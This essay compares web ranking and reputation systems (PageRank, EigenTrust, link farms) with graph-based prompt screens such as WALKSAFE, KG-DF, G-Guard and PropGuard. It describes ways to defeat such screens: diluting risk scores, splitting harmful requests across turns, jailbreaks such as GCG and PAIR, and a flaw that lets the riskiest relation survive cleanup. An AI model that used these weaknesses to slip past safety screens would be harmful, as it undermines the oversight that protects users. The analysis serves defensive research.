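# What link spam and reputation attacks teach about graph-based risk scoring of prompts

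## How scores spread through a graph

Graph-based risk scoring assesses whether a request to an AI system is dangerous, based on the connections among the things the request mentions. A prompt screen checks a user's prompt before a language model answers, and may block or rewrite it. Some screens first break the prompt into triples, statements of the form (entity, relation, entity) such as (hydrogen, can be, explosive), and join the triples into an entity-relation graph. Each relation gets an edge risk score, a number from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it looks by itself. The screen then combines these scores, or spreads them over the graph, to reach a verdict on the whole prompt.

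Methods for spreading scores through a graph are older than language models. Search engines began using them in the late 1990s to rank web pages. A few years later, designers of peer-to-peer networks, in which users download files directly from one another's computers, used them to decide which users to trust. People soon had reasons to cheat both kinds of system, and two decades of attacks and defenses followed. Graph-based prompt screens have no comparable history, because few of them have faced an attacker who knows how they work.

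### Random walks and PageRank

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. On the web, the nodes are pages and the edges are hyperlinks, which have a direction because page A can link to page B without B linking back. The simplest way to measure a page's importance is to count the links that point to it, but then a link from an abandoned hobby page counts as much as one from a national newspaper. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (Page, Brin, Motwani and Winograd, 1998) proposed a score that depends on where a page's links come from, and explained it using a hypothetical web surfer who clicks at random.

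*PageRank Beyond the Web* (Gleich, 2014) describes a surfer who tosses a coin, usually a heavily biased one, at every page. On heads the surfer follows a random link from the current page, and on tails the surfer jumps to a page chosen without regard to the current one. This is a random walk. The probability of heads is the damping factor, c, and a page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

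Written as an equation, in the form that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, use, this becomes

p = cT′p + (1 − c)/N

Here p is the list of all the scores, one per page, and N is the number of pages. T is the transition matrix, a table with a row and a column for every page. If page i links to page j, the entry in row i and column j is 1 divided by the number of links that leave page i; otherwise it is 0. The prime means that the table's rows and columns are swapped, so that each page's score is calculated from the pages that link to it. The last term, (1 − c)/N, is the same for every page and represents the random jumps. To calculate one page's score, we divide the score of each page that links to it by that linking page's number of outgoing links, add up the results, multiply by c, and add (1 − c)/N.

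Three pages are enough to see it work. Suppose A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With the common choice c = 0.85, the jump term is 0.15/3 = 0.05, and the scores must satisfy

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C

B = 0.05 + 0.425 × A

C = 0.05 + 0.425 × A + 0.85 × B

The figure 0.425 is half of 0.85, because A splits its score between two links. Substituting the second line into the third gives C = 0.0925 + 0.786 × A. Substituting that into the first gives A = 0.1286 + 0.668 × A, so A is 0.388, B is 0.215 and C is 0.397. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores almost twice as high because it receives the whole contribution of C, the top-scoring page, while B receives half of A's.

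To solve billions of such equations, a computer repeats a calculation instead of using substitution. It starts from any reasonable guess, works out the right-hand side, and feeds the result back in as the next guess. Gleich shows that the equations always have exactly one solution and that the total error after k rounds is at most 2 × c^k. By this bound, reaching the limit of ordinary computer precision takes at most 3,656 rounds for c = 0.99 and 227 for c = 0.85.

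The damping factor also sets how far influence travels. Each link multiplies a contribution by c, so after ten links about 20% of it remains at c = 0.85 and about 0.1% at c = 0.5. Gleich's survey includes two examples of lower values. A study of scientific citations recommended 0.5, and an image-captioning system worked best at 0.1 or 0.2, which its designers attributed to the small number of steps between any two nodes in their network. The graph of a single prompt is small in the same way, so a value that suits the web won't necessarily suit it.

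The mathematics works on any set of nodes, not just web pages, and with any rule for how likely the walker is to take each edge. A designer can therefore make the walker more likely to take some edges than others. Gleich describes a 2010 method called FactRank, a forerunner of the entity-relation graph. It extracted simple subject-verb-object statements from web text, connected statements about the same things, and ran a version of PageRank to find the ones most likely to be correct.

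### Choosing where the walker starts

Anyone who can create pages can use the jump term to raise another page's score. Suppose we add a fourth page, D, to the example. D links to A, and no page links to D. D still receives its share of the random jumps, now 0.15/4 = 0.0375, and passes 85% of it to A, which is enough to move A ahead of C in the ranking.

Changing the destination of the jumps removes the gift. In the seeded version the walker, on tails, goes only to nodes from a chosen list, and the equation becomes

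p = cT′p + (1 − c)s

where s gives each chosen node its share of the jumps and gives every other node zero. These chosen nodes are the seeds; in a trust system a seed is a node whose status somebody has fixed by hand. Haveliwala (2002), in *Topic-Sensitive PageRank*, used the idea for relevance, not security, and computed several sets of scores, each leaning toward pages on one topic. If B is the only seed in the example, D gets nothing and so has nothing to pass on.

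| Page | Ordinary PageRank, three pages | Ordinary PageRank, D added | Seeded at B, with or without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.388 | 0.387 | 0.327 |
| B | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.289 |
| C | 0.397 | 0.374 | 0.384 |
| D | – | 0.038 | 0 |

D stays at zero only as long as no page within the walker's reach links to it, so one careless link from A would raise its score. More generally, Gleich explains that when the seeds sit in a region with few connections to the rest of the graph, scores stay high inside that region and close to zero outside it. A defender therefore wants the seeds and honest nodes in one region and the attacker in another, with few links between them.

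*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applies the same equation to the ratings that users of a file-sharing network, called peers, give each other. Each peer keeps a tally for every other peer, equal to the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. Negative tallies count as zero, and each peer's remaining tallies are scaled to add up to 1. For example, a peer with tallies of 6, 2 and -5 for three neighbors gives them 0.75, 0.25 and 0. These fractions replace the link shares in T. The walker moves from peer to peer along good ratings and occasionally jumps back to a small set of pre-trusted peers, such as the people who built the network.

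The scaling stops a malicious peer from giving its friends arbitrarily large ratings. But Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives a peer who has sent someone five corrupt files the same score, zero, as a peer that person has never met. The scores are also only relative, so one peer can have twice the trust of another even if neither is trustworthy.

That second limitation matters for risk scoring because PageRank scores add up to 1 (or less, if some pages have no outgoing links) whether the graph describes a bomb recipe or a birthday party. A prompt screen can use a walk to find which parts of a graph to examine, but it has to use its edge risk scores to judge how dangerous those parts are.

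Badness can also spread through a graph, starting from known offenders instead of trusted seeds. The designer then has to decide which way suspicion should travel. If the walker follows links backward, a page becomes suspect by linking to bad pages. BadRank, one of the methods in Gleich's survey, works roughly this way. If the walker follows links forward, a page becomes suspect because bad pages link to it. Page owners normally control their outgoing links but not their incoming ones, so only the backward version blames them for something they did. An entity-relation graph doesn't offer such a clear choice, because grammar sets the direction of an edge like (hydrogen, can be, explosive), and neither "hydrogen" nor "explosive" has an owner who chose the connection.

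### What attackers want from a score

Three kinds of attack recur. In a link farm, one owner sets up many pages and links them to raise the score of a target page. In a sybil attack, one attacker runs many false identities, called sybils, which can vouch for each other as if they were independent. In camouflage, an attacker adds good behavior or harmless connections to hide bad ones. Attackers can combine these methods. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) describes the "honey pot", a set of pages with useful information that attracts honest links and quietly passes the benefit on to a spam page. This uses camouflage to support a link farm.

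On the web, the attacker nearly always wants a higher score. Searchers look at the first five or ten results, as Farooq notes, so few of them see a page ranked fortieth. In file sharing, attackers also want to lower other people's scores. Kamvar and colleagues consider malicious groups whose members rate each other highly and everyone else poorly, so that other people download from them. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, a 2007 report by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, calls the first motive self-promotion and the second slander. It adds whitewashing, in which a user with a ruined reputation comes back under a new name.

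Attackers of a prompt screen push scores in the opposite directions. Someone who wants a dangerous answer needs a lower risk score for their own prompt. Someone who wants to damage the service, or to keep others away from a subject, needs a higher risk score for other people's prompts, so that the screen turns away harmless requests. Refusing a harmless request because it looks dangerous is called over-refusal, and it is already common without attacks.

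Scoring risk instead of trust also changes where a stranger starts. A trust system should start strangers at the bottom, so that an attacker has to work to raise their score, while a risk system starts them with a clean record. Hoffman and colleagues point out that reputation systems built only on negative feedback are especially open to whitewashing, because a newcomer scores as well as someone with years of good conduct. A screen that starts from zero risk and adds risk only for what it recognizes as dangerous is built the same way, so an unfamiliar word for a known poison scores zero, as a newcomer would. This is an analogy, not an experimental finding, but it rests on how the scores are built.

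Slander uses false negative reports to damage another user's reputation. Hoffman and colleagues observe that a system which counts only positive events is immune to slander, since there are no negative reports to fake. But honest users of such a system can't report a cheat either. A risk score consists of negative reports, so it can't have this immunity.

### How prompts are screened now

Most public information about screening at Anthropic, a leading AI company, describes trained classifiers, not graphs. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that detect when the main model, Claude Fable 5, receives a request in a protected area or produces something harmful. Staff write rules for what to allow and block, turn them into training examples, and retrain the classifier if it makes too many mistakes. When the classifier fires, a less capable model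 answers instead. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5, and an August 2026 update cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) and the research paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describe a two-stage system. A detector that needs very little compute checks the main model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a stronger classifier, which examines the user's request and the model's answer together. Over a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and deliberately blocks some that are probably fine as a "safety margin". Its cybersecurity safeguards also include access controls, the main model's own safety training and later monitoring.

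Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for adding a graph in *WALKSAFE*, a method that uses a random walk to find and remove risky relations. First, danger can come from a combination of statements. They argue that "Someone consults hydrogen" and "hydrogen can be explosive" are each harmless but together suggest an intent to make explosives. Second, refusing a whole prompt discards whatever was useful in it, whereas a graph lets the system remove the harmful relation and answer the rest.

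The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a classifier that reads the entire prompt also has both statements to work with. Anthropic began checking requests and answers together because attackers were hiding the connection between them. The statements in the hydrogen example could also come from any chemistry student who has read a safety label. The second reason is better, because the usual classifier judges the text as a whole, while a graph can show which relation caused the trouble. But this is useful only if the scores are right, which is the same problem search engines had.

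### What decides whether an old attack works

The people who create a graph's edges differ from system to system. On the web, each page's owner writes its outgoing links, but strangers can add links wherever the page lets them post. Comment sections on respected newspaper sites were abused so badly in this way that search companies introduced a "nofollow" tag to mark links that nobody should take as an endorsement. According to Gleich, Google then counted the tagged links when dividing up a page's score but passed nothing through them, so a page with three ordinary links and two tagged ones sent a fifth of its score along each ordinary link and the rest nowhere. In file sharing, the edges are other users' ratings. In a prompt screen, the user writes the text and a language model extracts the triples from it. An attacker therefore supplies nearly all the raw material for the graph of their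 own prompt, but not the risk scores on its edges.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assume that every link farm has a maximum size, because domain names, hosting and hardware cost money and running the farm takes the owner's time. Reputation systems can deliberately make identities harder to obtain, and Hoffman and colleagues mention requiring a payment or a computation for each one. Adding an entity to a prompt takes only a few words, so a defense that relied on nodes being hard to create has to limit something else.

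The web graph persists, and EigenTrust depends on each peer's record of past downloads. A prompt screen can instead build a fresh graph for each prompt and discard it afterward, which leaves an attacker no history to manipulate and no shared data to corrupt. But such a screen can't detect someone who asks for a dangerous procedure in ten innocent-looking pieces on ten different days. A graph that accumulates across users could catch that person, but it would also let one user's prompts affect how another's are handled.

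A prompt's score depends on how the risks of its relations are combined. If a prompt has one relation at risk 0.9 and an attacker adds nine harmless ones at 0.1, the average drops from 0.9 to 0.18, the maximum stays at 0.9, and the sum rises to 1.8. Lowering the average this way is called dilution. It fails against the maximum and the sum because they are monotone, meaning that extra relations can never lower them. However, the sum can rate a long, harmless prompt as riskier than the dangerous one, since twenty relations at 0.1 add up to 2.0.

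## How entity-relation graphs are used to screen prompts

WALKSAFE uses random walks over an entity-relation graph, which makes it unusually similar to the ranking methods of early search engines. Pan and colleagues use the walks to prepare training examples for a small language model. The trained model then screens prompts itself, so WALKSAFE doesn't run a walk on each incoming prompt.

### How WALKSAFE prepares its examples

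Pan and colleagues start with a collection of prompts and use DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, to list the triples in each one. Anything the model misses is left out of the later steps. They then join the triples from all the prompts into one global graph, in which each prompt forms a small local graph.

Perspective, a classifier of abusive language, then gives each edge a risk score, r, using only that edge's triple. It turns the triple into a list of numbers, adds them up using fixed weights, and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

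Each edge also has a walk probability of 1 − r, so the walker tends to avoid risky edges. Pan and colleagues run many rounds of walks and record how often the walker crosses each edge, called its walk frequency, f. They describe no seeds or random jumps, and so no equivalent of PageRank's damping factor.

The cleanup of a single prompt then goes as follows:

1. Multiply each edge's frequency in the local graph by its risk. The product, f × r, is the edge's walk score.
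2. Remove the edge with the highest walk score.
3. Recalculate the local risk, which is the average of f × r over the remaining edges.
4. Stop if the local risk is below α times the global risk, which is the same average for the graph of all the prompts. Otherwise, start again.

The factor α sets how strict the cleanup is. The target is relative, so riskier material elsewhere in the collection loosens it. Harmless relations in the prompt itself can lower the local average.

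Pan and colleagues build a new query from the remaining triples and have DeepSeek-R1 answer it. Each training example contains the original graph, the safe graph, the safe query and the answer. The small model learns to generate all four from the original prompt alone.

After training, screening a prompt no longer requires running a walk or consulting Perspective. An attacker faces a language model trained to imitate that procedure, so a flaw in the formulas affects the model only through its training examples. If a company ran the walk on live prompts instead, an attacker could target the formulas directly.

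A second stage of training uses reinforcement learning. In the standard method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to one prompt and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. Pan and colleagues' version, Bi-GRPO, uses two groups of answers, one to the original prompt and one to the safe query. Two other models grade the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, and answers also earn points for following the required format. An answer to the safe query earns extra reward if it scores higher than the corresponding answer to the original prompt.

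### What the experiments found

Pan and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on TET, a set of prompts meant to provoke toxic answers. They used Perspective to rate the answers for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, and averaged the six scores. A separate model rated helpfulness. Each cell in the table gives average toxicity (lower is better), then helpfulness (higher is better).

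| Model | Before training | Full WALKSAFE | Fixed threshold instead of the walk | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.22 / −0.12 | 3.25 / 1.41 | 6.62 / 0.73 | 6.70 / 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.17 / 0.04 | 6.80 / 2.58 | 11.27 / 2.10 | 14.03 / 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.73 / 0.17 | 15.62 / 1.00 | 18.24 / 0.85 | 20.45 / 0.65 |

All three models became less toxic and more helpful, and all three did worse without the walk. On Llama, a graph with a fixed risk threshold was hardly better than using the model's own risk rating without a graph, so nearly all of the graph's benefit appeared only with the walk. Bi-GRPO mainly improved helpfulness. With ordinary GRPO, Llama's toxicity rose only to 3.41, but helpfulness dropped to 0.35.

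Some comparisons with other systems are less impressive. Qwen2.5 trained with STAIR, another training method, had a toxicity of 7.09, close to the 6.80 it had with WALKSAFE, but a helpfulness of only 0.10. The trained Qwen3 model was still more toxic than GPT-4o, an older commercial model that scored 10.28 without this training.

A bigger problem is that the experiment uses Perspective both to score the edges that the walk removes and to grade the final answers. Removing content that Perspective flags from the training prompts should improve the model's Perspective scores, regardless of the effect on other kinds of danger. The evaluation isn't entirely circular, since a different model supplies the harmlessness reward in Bi-GRPO. But none of Perspective's six categories covers dangerous technical knowledge, and a polite question about growing a pathogen needn't contain an insult, a swear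 word or a threat. The results are therefore evidence about abusive language, but not much about dangers such as the explosives in Pan and colleagues' hydrogen example.

Pan and colleagues also compared how the walk and DeepSeek-R1 sorted the same relations into safe and harmful. They used an F1 score, which combines the share of a method's selections that are correct with the share of the correct items that it finds. The walk scored higher than the small models' own judgment but stayed below 0.35, which is roughly what a method would score if a third of its selections were correct and it found a third of the correct items. The researchers call DeepSeek-R1 a "human-level" reference, but it also extracted the triples and wrote the training answers. If its judgment is good enough to serve as the reference, it isn't obvious why it shouldn't choose the relations to remove.

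The study will soon be harder to repeat because Perspective API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Models already trained with WALKSAFE will keep working, but preparing new examples or grading new answers will require another classifier. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for the tools that researchers use to evaluate language models.

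### Why the riskiest relation may survive

The walker's rule of avoiding risky edges conflicts with the cleanup's rule of removing edges with a high product of risk and frequency. The calculation below follows from the published formulas, not from an experiment, and Pan and colleagues don't discuss the case.

Suppose an entity is a hub with three edges, whose risks r are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The walker chooses among them in proportion to 1 − r and returns to the hub after each crossing. The values of 1 − r are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which add up to 1.5, so the walker chooses the edges about 7%, 33% and 60% of the time, respectively.

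| Edge risk r | Walk frequency f | Walk score f × r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.060 |

The middling edge is removed first. The most dangerous edge ties with the most harmless one because the walker rarely crosses the dangerous edge. Once the middling edge is gone, the frequencies become 0.1 for the dangerous edge and 0.9 for the harmless one, and the two tie again at 0.09 each. If the dangerous edge had a risk of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the harmless edge would be removed next.

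The cleanup may stop before it removes the 0.9 edge. Removing the middling edge lowers the average walk score from 0.096 to 0.090, so if the stopping point lies between those figures, the 0.9 edge stays in the "safe" graph.

In general, the walk score at a hub is proportional to r × (1 − r), which peaks at a risk of 0.5 and falls to zero at a risk of 1. Of any two edges, the riskier one is removed first only if their risks add up to less than 1. This may help reconcile the calculation with the experiments. If Perspective rarely scores a short factual triple above 0.5, the order is nearly always right, and the formula fails only on the most blatant relations. The ablation can't test this explanation, because it compares the walk with a fixed threshold. It would be more informative to compare the walk with a method that removes the edge with the highest r first and keeps the same stopping rule.

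The result depends on the walker having a choice. Suppose instead that an edge of risk 0.1 leads from A to B, an edge of risk 0.9 leads from B to C, and the walker can only go forward. It crosses both edges equally often, so their walk scores are 0.05 and 0.45, and the dangerous edge goes first, as it should. This assumes that the walker always moves on. If the walker instead crosses an edge of risk r with probability 1 − r and otherwise stops, it crosses the first edge in 90% of walks and the second in 9%. Multiplying these rates by the risks gives 0.09 and 0.081, so the harmless edge goes first. Pan and colleagues give the walk probability of each edge but don't specify which of these rules the walker follows.

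If the walker can cross edges in both directions, the hub's problem affects the whole graph. On any connected graph, a long enough walk crosses each edge in proportion to 1 − r, however the edges are arranged. Sorting a plain list of triples by r × (1 − r) would therefore give the same order of removal as the graph.

A random walk weighted toward risky edges would avoid this problem. If the walk probabilities were proportional to r, the hub's scores would be proportional to r squared, and the 0.9 edge would rank first by a wide margin.

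That change wouldn't make the method detect dangerous combinations like the one in the hydrogen example. Perspective scores each triple separately, so both edges in that example start with a low risk. Multiplying that risk by the walk frequency, which is a fraction, lowers it further. The calculation never raises the risk of two edges for sharing an entity. The small model may still learn something about combinations from DeepSeek-R1's answers, but not from the walk.

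### Matching a prompt to a fixed graph

*KG-DF* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense of the same name that uses a graph without a walker. The graph is a knowledge graph, a stored set of triples that doesn't change between prompts. It covers 16 areas of safety, such as fraud and malware, and 15 of general knowledge, such as music and medicine. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote batches of 200 sentences about each topic and then reduced them to triples.

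When a prompt arrives, GPT-3.5 picks out its keywords. An embedding model turns the keywords into lists of numbers, giving similar meanings similar lists, and compares them with every triple in the library. KG-DF attaches the best match to the prompt as a warning. For a request about infiltrating a government agency, the match was (hack corporate network instructions, illegal, crime). The main model must first turn the warning into a sentence and then decide whether to answer.

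Liu and colleagues tested KG-DF against three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. GCG adds a computer-optimized string that looks like gibberish, while PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a request until it works. On Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safeguards, KG-DF cut the success rate of GCG from 88% to 0%, TAP from 34% to 0% and PAIR from 88% to 6%. On GPT-4, it cut TAP from 20% to 0% and PAIR from 34% to 0%. Across the five models in the study, KG-DF wrongly flagged 3% to 8% of safe prompts, and the rated quality of answers to ordinary questions went up.

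It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the graph. Self-Reminder, a defense that only adds instructions to behave safely, also reduced GCG's success rate to 0% on Vicuna, though PAIR still succeeded 18% of the time. The wording of the warning also made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues put the same triple next to the prompt without asking the model to consider it first, 13% of attacks succeeded, compared with none under the full procedure. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with a crude word-counting method, whose keywords had only 37% similarity to the original prompts, attack success rose from 0% to just 9%. A relevant match helps, but much of the protection seems to come from telling the model to stop and think about safety. A test with a randomly chosen warning would have separated the two effects.

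KG-DF doesn't give its triples risk scores, and no triple affects another, so storing the library as a list would produce the same warnings. This independence protects it from attacks that depend on links between nodes, such as link farms. An attacker could instead exploit the matching, because a request that resembles a harmless triple more closely than a harmful one brings up the wrong warning. All three jailbreaks are older than KG-DF, and Liu and colleagues don't report one designed to exploit this.

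KG-DF also passes its findings to a language model as text, which the model can misread. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (2026) examined models that use a graph to defend against fraud, and attributed the tradeoff between safety and usefulness to how the model used the graph information, not to the network that produced it. High risk scores made the model more cautious, but low scores didn't make it less cautious. The paper recommends showing the graph information only when the risk score passes a threshold, whereas KG-DF always shows its best match, even a poor one.

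### Following associations to a hidden meaning

Some harmful messages look harmless. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of white powder with a contact number, which together suggest a drug sale. The paper's method builds one tree of associations from the picture and another from the text. A language model proposes up to six associated concepts for each node, such as cocaine for white flour, and estimates the strength of each association. Each node's association strengths add up to 1, like the link shares in PageRank.

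The method then checks whether any concept from the picture's tree forms a toxic combination, taken from a list, with any concept from the text's tree. If it finds such a pair, it multiplies the association strengths along both paths and subtracts the result from 1 to get a "covertness" score, which measures how well hidden the meaning is.

In PageRank, a long path carries less influence than a short one. Here the length of the path affects only the covertness score, and any match marks the message as toxic. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the path from the picture led from a flange to a weapon component, and the path from the text led from "items with undefined function" to the sale of weapon parts. The covertness score was 0.993, so the combined strength of the two paths was 0.007. The researchers had built that case to be about weapons. But with six associations per node, each tree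 can have 216 concepts three steps from its starting point. That makes 46,656 pairs between two trees, and some innocent messages will produce a toxic pair by chance.

This happened in the experiments, where a model receives the trees and makes the decision. On a set of 2,122 covertly toxic messages, the trees raised the share that Google's Gemma 3 model caught from 26% to 79%, and the share that Llama 3.2 Vision caught from 33% to 96%. But the set contained no harmless messages, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. When Wu and colleagues mixed in harmless messages, the trees raised accuracy on their own dataset from 42% to 55% but lowered it on the other two, from 65% to 54% and from 74% to 49%.

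Wu and colleagues defend the method with a measure that gives more weight to catching toxic messages than to avoiding false alarms, and scores on this measure improved on all three datasets. They argue that missing a toxic message harms society more than wrongly flagging a harmless one. That weighting may be reasonable when a human moderator checks the flagged items, but it's a poor standard for a prompt screen that turns people away automatically, since most of them want nothing harmful.

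### Graphs of whole conversations

Some screens build one graph for a whole conversation to catch requests split over several prompts. *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks when the Yahoo data breach occurred, which weaknesses the intruders exploited, and then how people typically gain access to email accounts in such breaches. The paper's system, G-Guard, extracts the entities from each query, adds a node for the query, and merges the result with the graph of the conversation so far.

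G-Guard classifies the latest query with a graph neural network. Each node starts with a list of numbers that represents its text. In each round of a process called message passing, the network combines every node's list with those of its neighbors, so after two rounds a node's list reflects nodes two steps away. An entity from the first question can therefore affect how G-Guard classifies the fifth. Message passing resembles the repeated calculation behind PageRank, but the network learns in training how to combine the lists instead of following a fixed rule.

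G-Guard also uses something like a seed. It searches a collection of short, labeled queries for the one most similar to the conversation and adds that query to the graph with its label, "harmful" or "benign". It weights the link between that query and the conversation's latest query by their similarity.

On tests derived from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, G-Guard was right 53% of the time using the conversation graph alone, little better than chance, and 76% of the time with the labeled node added. Two standard safety classifiers scored 50% because they flagged almost nothing. Most of G-Guard's benefit therefore came from the labeled node. However, Huang and colleagues took both the labeled attack queries and the test conversations from JailbreakBench, a similar benchmark called HarmBench, and GPT-4o, so the network may have been given a labeled query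 very similar to the one it was judging. They acknowledge that its performance on new kinds of attack is uncertain.

To keep the graph small in long conversations, G-Guard drops entities that appear only in queries it has rated as less relevant. Huang and colleagues admit that this can remove important context when someone spreads a harmful request over many turns, which is the kind of attack the graph is meant to detect.

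CogGSE, a newer system presented in *Cognitive Analysis Graph-Guided Multi-Turn Safety Enhancement for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), carries forward less information from earlier turns. It builds a graph of the reasoning behind each question, retrieves relevant graphs from earlier turns, and keeps only the nodes that concern safety. The model then uses these nodes to guide its answer.

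### Tracing an infection through a group of agents

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running a program or sending a message. When several agents work together, a malicious instruction that reaches one can spread to the others. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph in which each node is one agent during one round of work. Edges connect each agent to itself in the next round and to any other agent that used its message.

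The PropGuard system first runs a graph neural network over the agents' responses to give each node a preliminary risk score. The highest-scoring nodes become starting points for an "inspector", a small language model that moves through the graph one node at a time, selecting each next node and when to stop. Another model then classifies the suspicious nodes as harmful or harmless. PropGuard treats harmful nodes that received nothing from other harmful nodes as the sources, repairs them, and reruns the later steps that depended on them.

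In groups with randomly arranged connections, PropGuard reduced the share of compromised agents from about 45% to 18% when the attack arrived in a prompt, and from 48% to 7% when it arrived through a tool. The preliminary scores weren't enough by themselves. When Yan and colleagues replaced the inspector with a rule that selected the highest-scoring nodes, 31% of agents remained compromised in the prompt attack. Removing the scores but keeping the inspector also left 31% compromised.

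An edge in this graph shows that one agent used another's message and may have been infected by it, so searching backward along the edge can find the cause. In an entity-relation graph, two triples may be linked because they share the word "hydrogen", but neither has made the other dangerous. Yan and colleagues could also check their results against simulated attacks whose paths they knew, whereas nobody has an independent record of how risk flows between the entities in a sentence.

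### Which systems spread risk

Several other systems from 2026 use message passing to score risk. *GRAD* (2026) describes a detector that uses a graph of the events in an agent's work so far to score each proposed action before the agent carries it out. If the score is too high, the agent has to make a new plan. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) presents FGLGuard, which scores each agent in a group using two rounds of messages from that agent's neighbors and sets its alarm threshold subject to a limit on over-refusal. *GraphShield* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead maps how information moves between words and layers inside the language model, so its graph contains no entities or relations for an attacker to write.

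The method most similar to an entity-relation screen comes from image generation. *From Concepts to Interactions* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents DGSR, which is designed to block a picture of a stabbing without removing the knife from a picture of a chef. Its nodes are phrases from the prompt, and an edge connects every pair. The edge weights depend on how closely two phrases coincide in the unfinished picture, and the system updates them as the picture develops. After two rounds of message passing, it gives each relation a score for how strongly to suppress it.

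The table sorts the main systems by whether a high risk in one place can make something connected to it look riskier.

| System | Nodes | What passes along the edges | Does it spread risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALKSAFE | Entities in prompts | A walker that avoids risky edges | No, each edge keeps its original risk |
| KG-DF | Entities in a fixed library | Nothing | No |
| Toxicity association graphs | Concepts linked to a picture or text | Associations | No, they only lead to a possible match |
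| G-Guard | Queries and entities in a conversation | Learned features, including a known label | Yes |
| PropGuard | Agents in each round of work | Learned features | Yes, in its preliminary scores |
| DGSR | Phrases in an image prompt | Learned features | Yes |
| *GRAD* | Events in an agent's work | Learned features | Yes |

The "no" for WALKSAFE needs a qualification, because its edges do affect one another's walk scores. In the hub example, raising the risk of the harmless edge from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the middling edge the safest way out of the hub. The walker then takes the middling edge more often, and its walk score rises from 0.167 to 0.357, although being the safest way out is no reason to suspect it.

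Gong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that spreading risk helps. They tested DGSR with and without message passing on four sets of prompts for violent images. On average, 45% of the prompts produced a violent image with message passing, and 54% did without it. When the graph was built from the text alone, without information from the image, 62% did. A prompt screen also has only the text, so it is comparable to this weakest version.

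Unlike most of these systems, DGSR has also been tested on attack prompts adapted to each defense under test. On the two of the four sets that used such prompts, violent images still appeared 47% and 58% of the time. DGSR did better than all eight other defenses on both sets.

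## Link farms and trusted starting points

DGSR's designers tested their screen on adapted attacks. Such tests show how often a screen fails, but not the most an attacker could gain. Researchers have calculated that maximum for link farms, which attack PageRank. The owner of a link farm collects the (1 − c)/N that each of its pages receives from random jumps and passes it all to a single target.

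### The best link farm

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina consider a link farm whose owner controls the links on one target page and k other pages, called boosting pages. If no outside page links to the farm, the owner does best when each boosting page links only to the target and the target links back to the boosting pages.

The target's score follows from two equations. Let p be the target's score and b the score of each boosting page. The target divides its score among k links, so

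b = (1 − c)/N + cp/k

p = (1 − c)/N + ckb

Substituting the first into the second gives p = (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N + c²p. Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − c², which equals (1 − c)(1 + c), leaves

p = (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and 100 boosting pages, the target scores 46.5/N. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/N, so the farm multiplies the target's score by about 310. The score grows almost in proportion to the number of boosting pages, and only the cost of running more pages limits it.

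If the target had no outgoing links, it would score (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N, or 12.9/N. Linking back to the boosting pages multiplies that score by 1/(1 − c²), or 3.6, because whatever leaves the target returns two clicks later at 72% of its size, then leaves and returns again. Links between boosting pages would only add a click and lose another 15%, and links to outside pages would send score out of the farm. The target could link to just one boosting page and score the same, but linking to all of them lets a search engine that finds the target find the whole farm.

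### Why farms form alliances

Two owners can both gain by having their targets link to each other and to nothing else. If the farms have k and m boosting pages, the first target then scores

p = (ck + c²m)/((1 + c)N) + 1/N

The table gives the scores for 202 pages arranged in three ways, as multiples of 1/N.

| Arrangement | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate farms with 100 boosting pages each | 46.5 | 46.5 |
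| The same farms, with the targets linked only to each other | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| One farm with 201 boosting pages | 92.9 | – |

Each ally gets nearly as much score as if it owned all the pages. The 202 pages have the same total score in every row, but in a separate farm more than half of it sits on boosting pages, where it is useless to the owner. In the alliance, the score keeps moving between the two targets, and each boosting page drops to the minimum of 0.15/N.

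Each side benefits in proportion to the size of the other side's farm. If one farm has 1,000 boosting pages and the other has 10, the small farm's target rises from 5/N to 396/N. The large farm's target rises only from 460/N to 464/N, so its owner would probably want to charge the small farm's owner.

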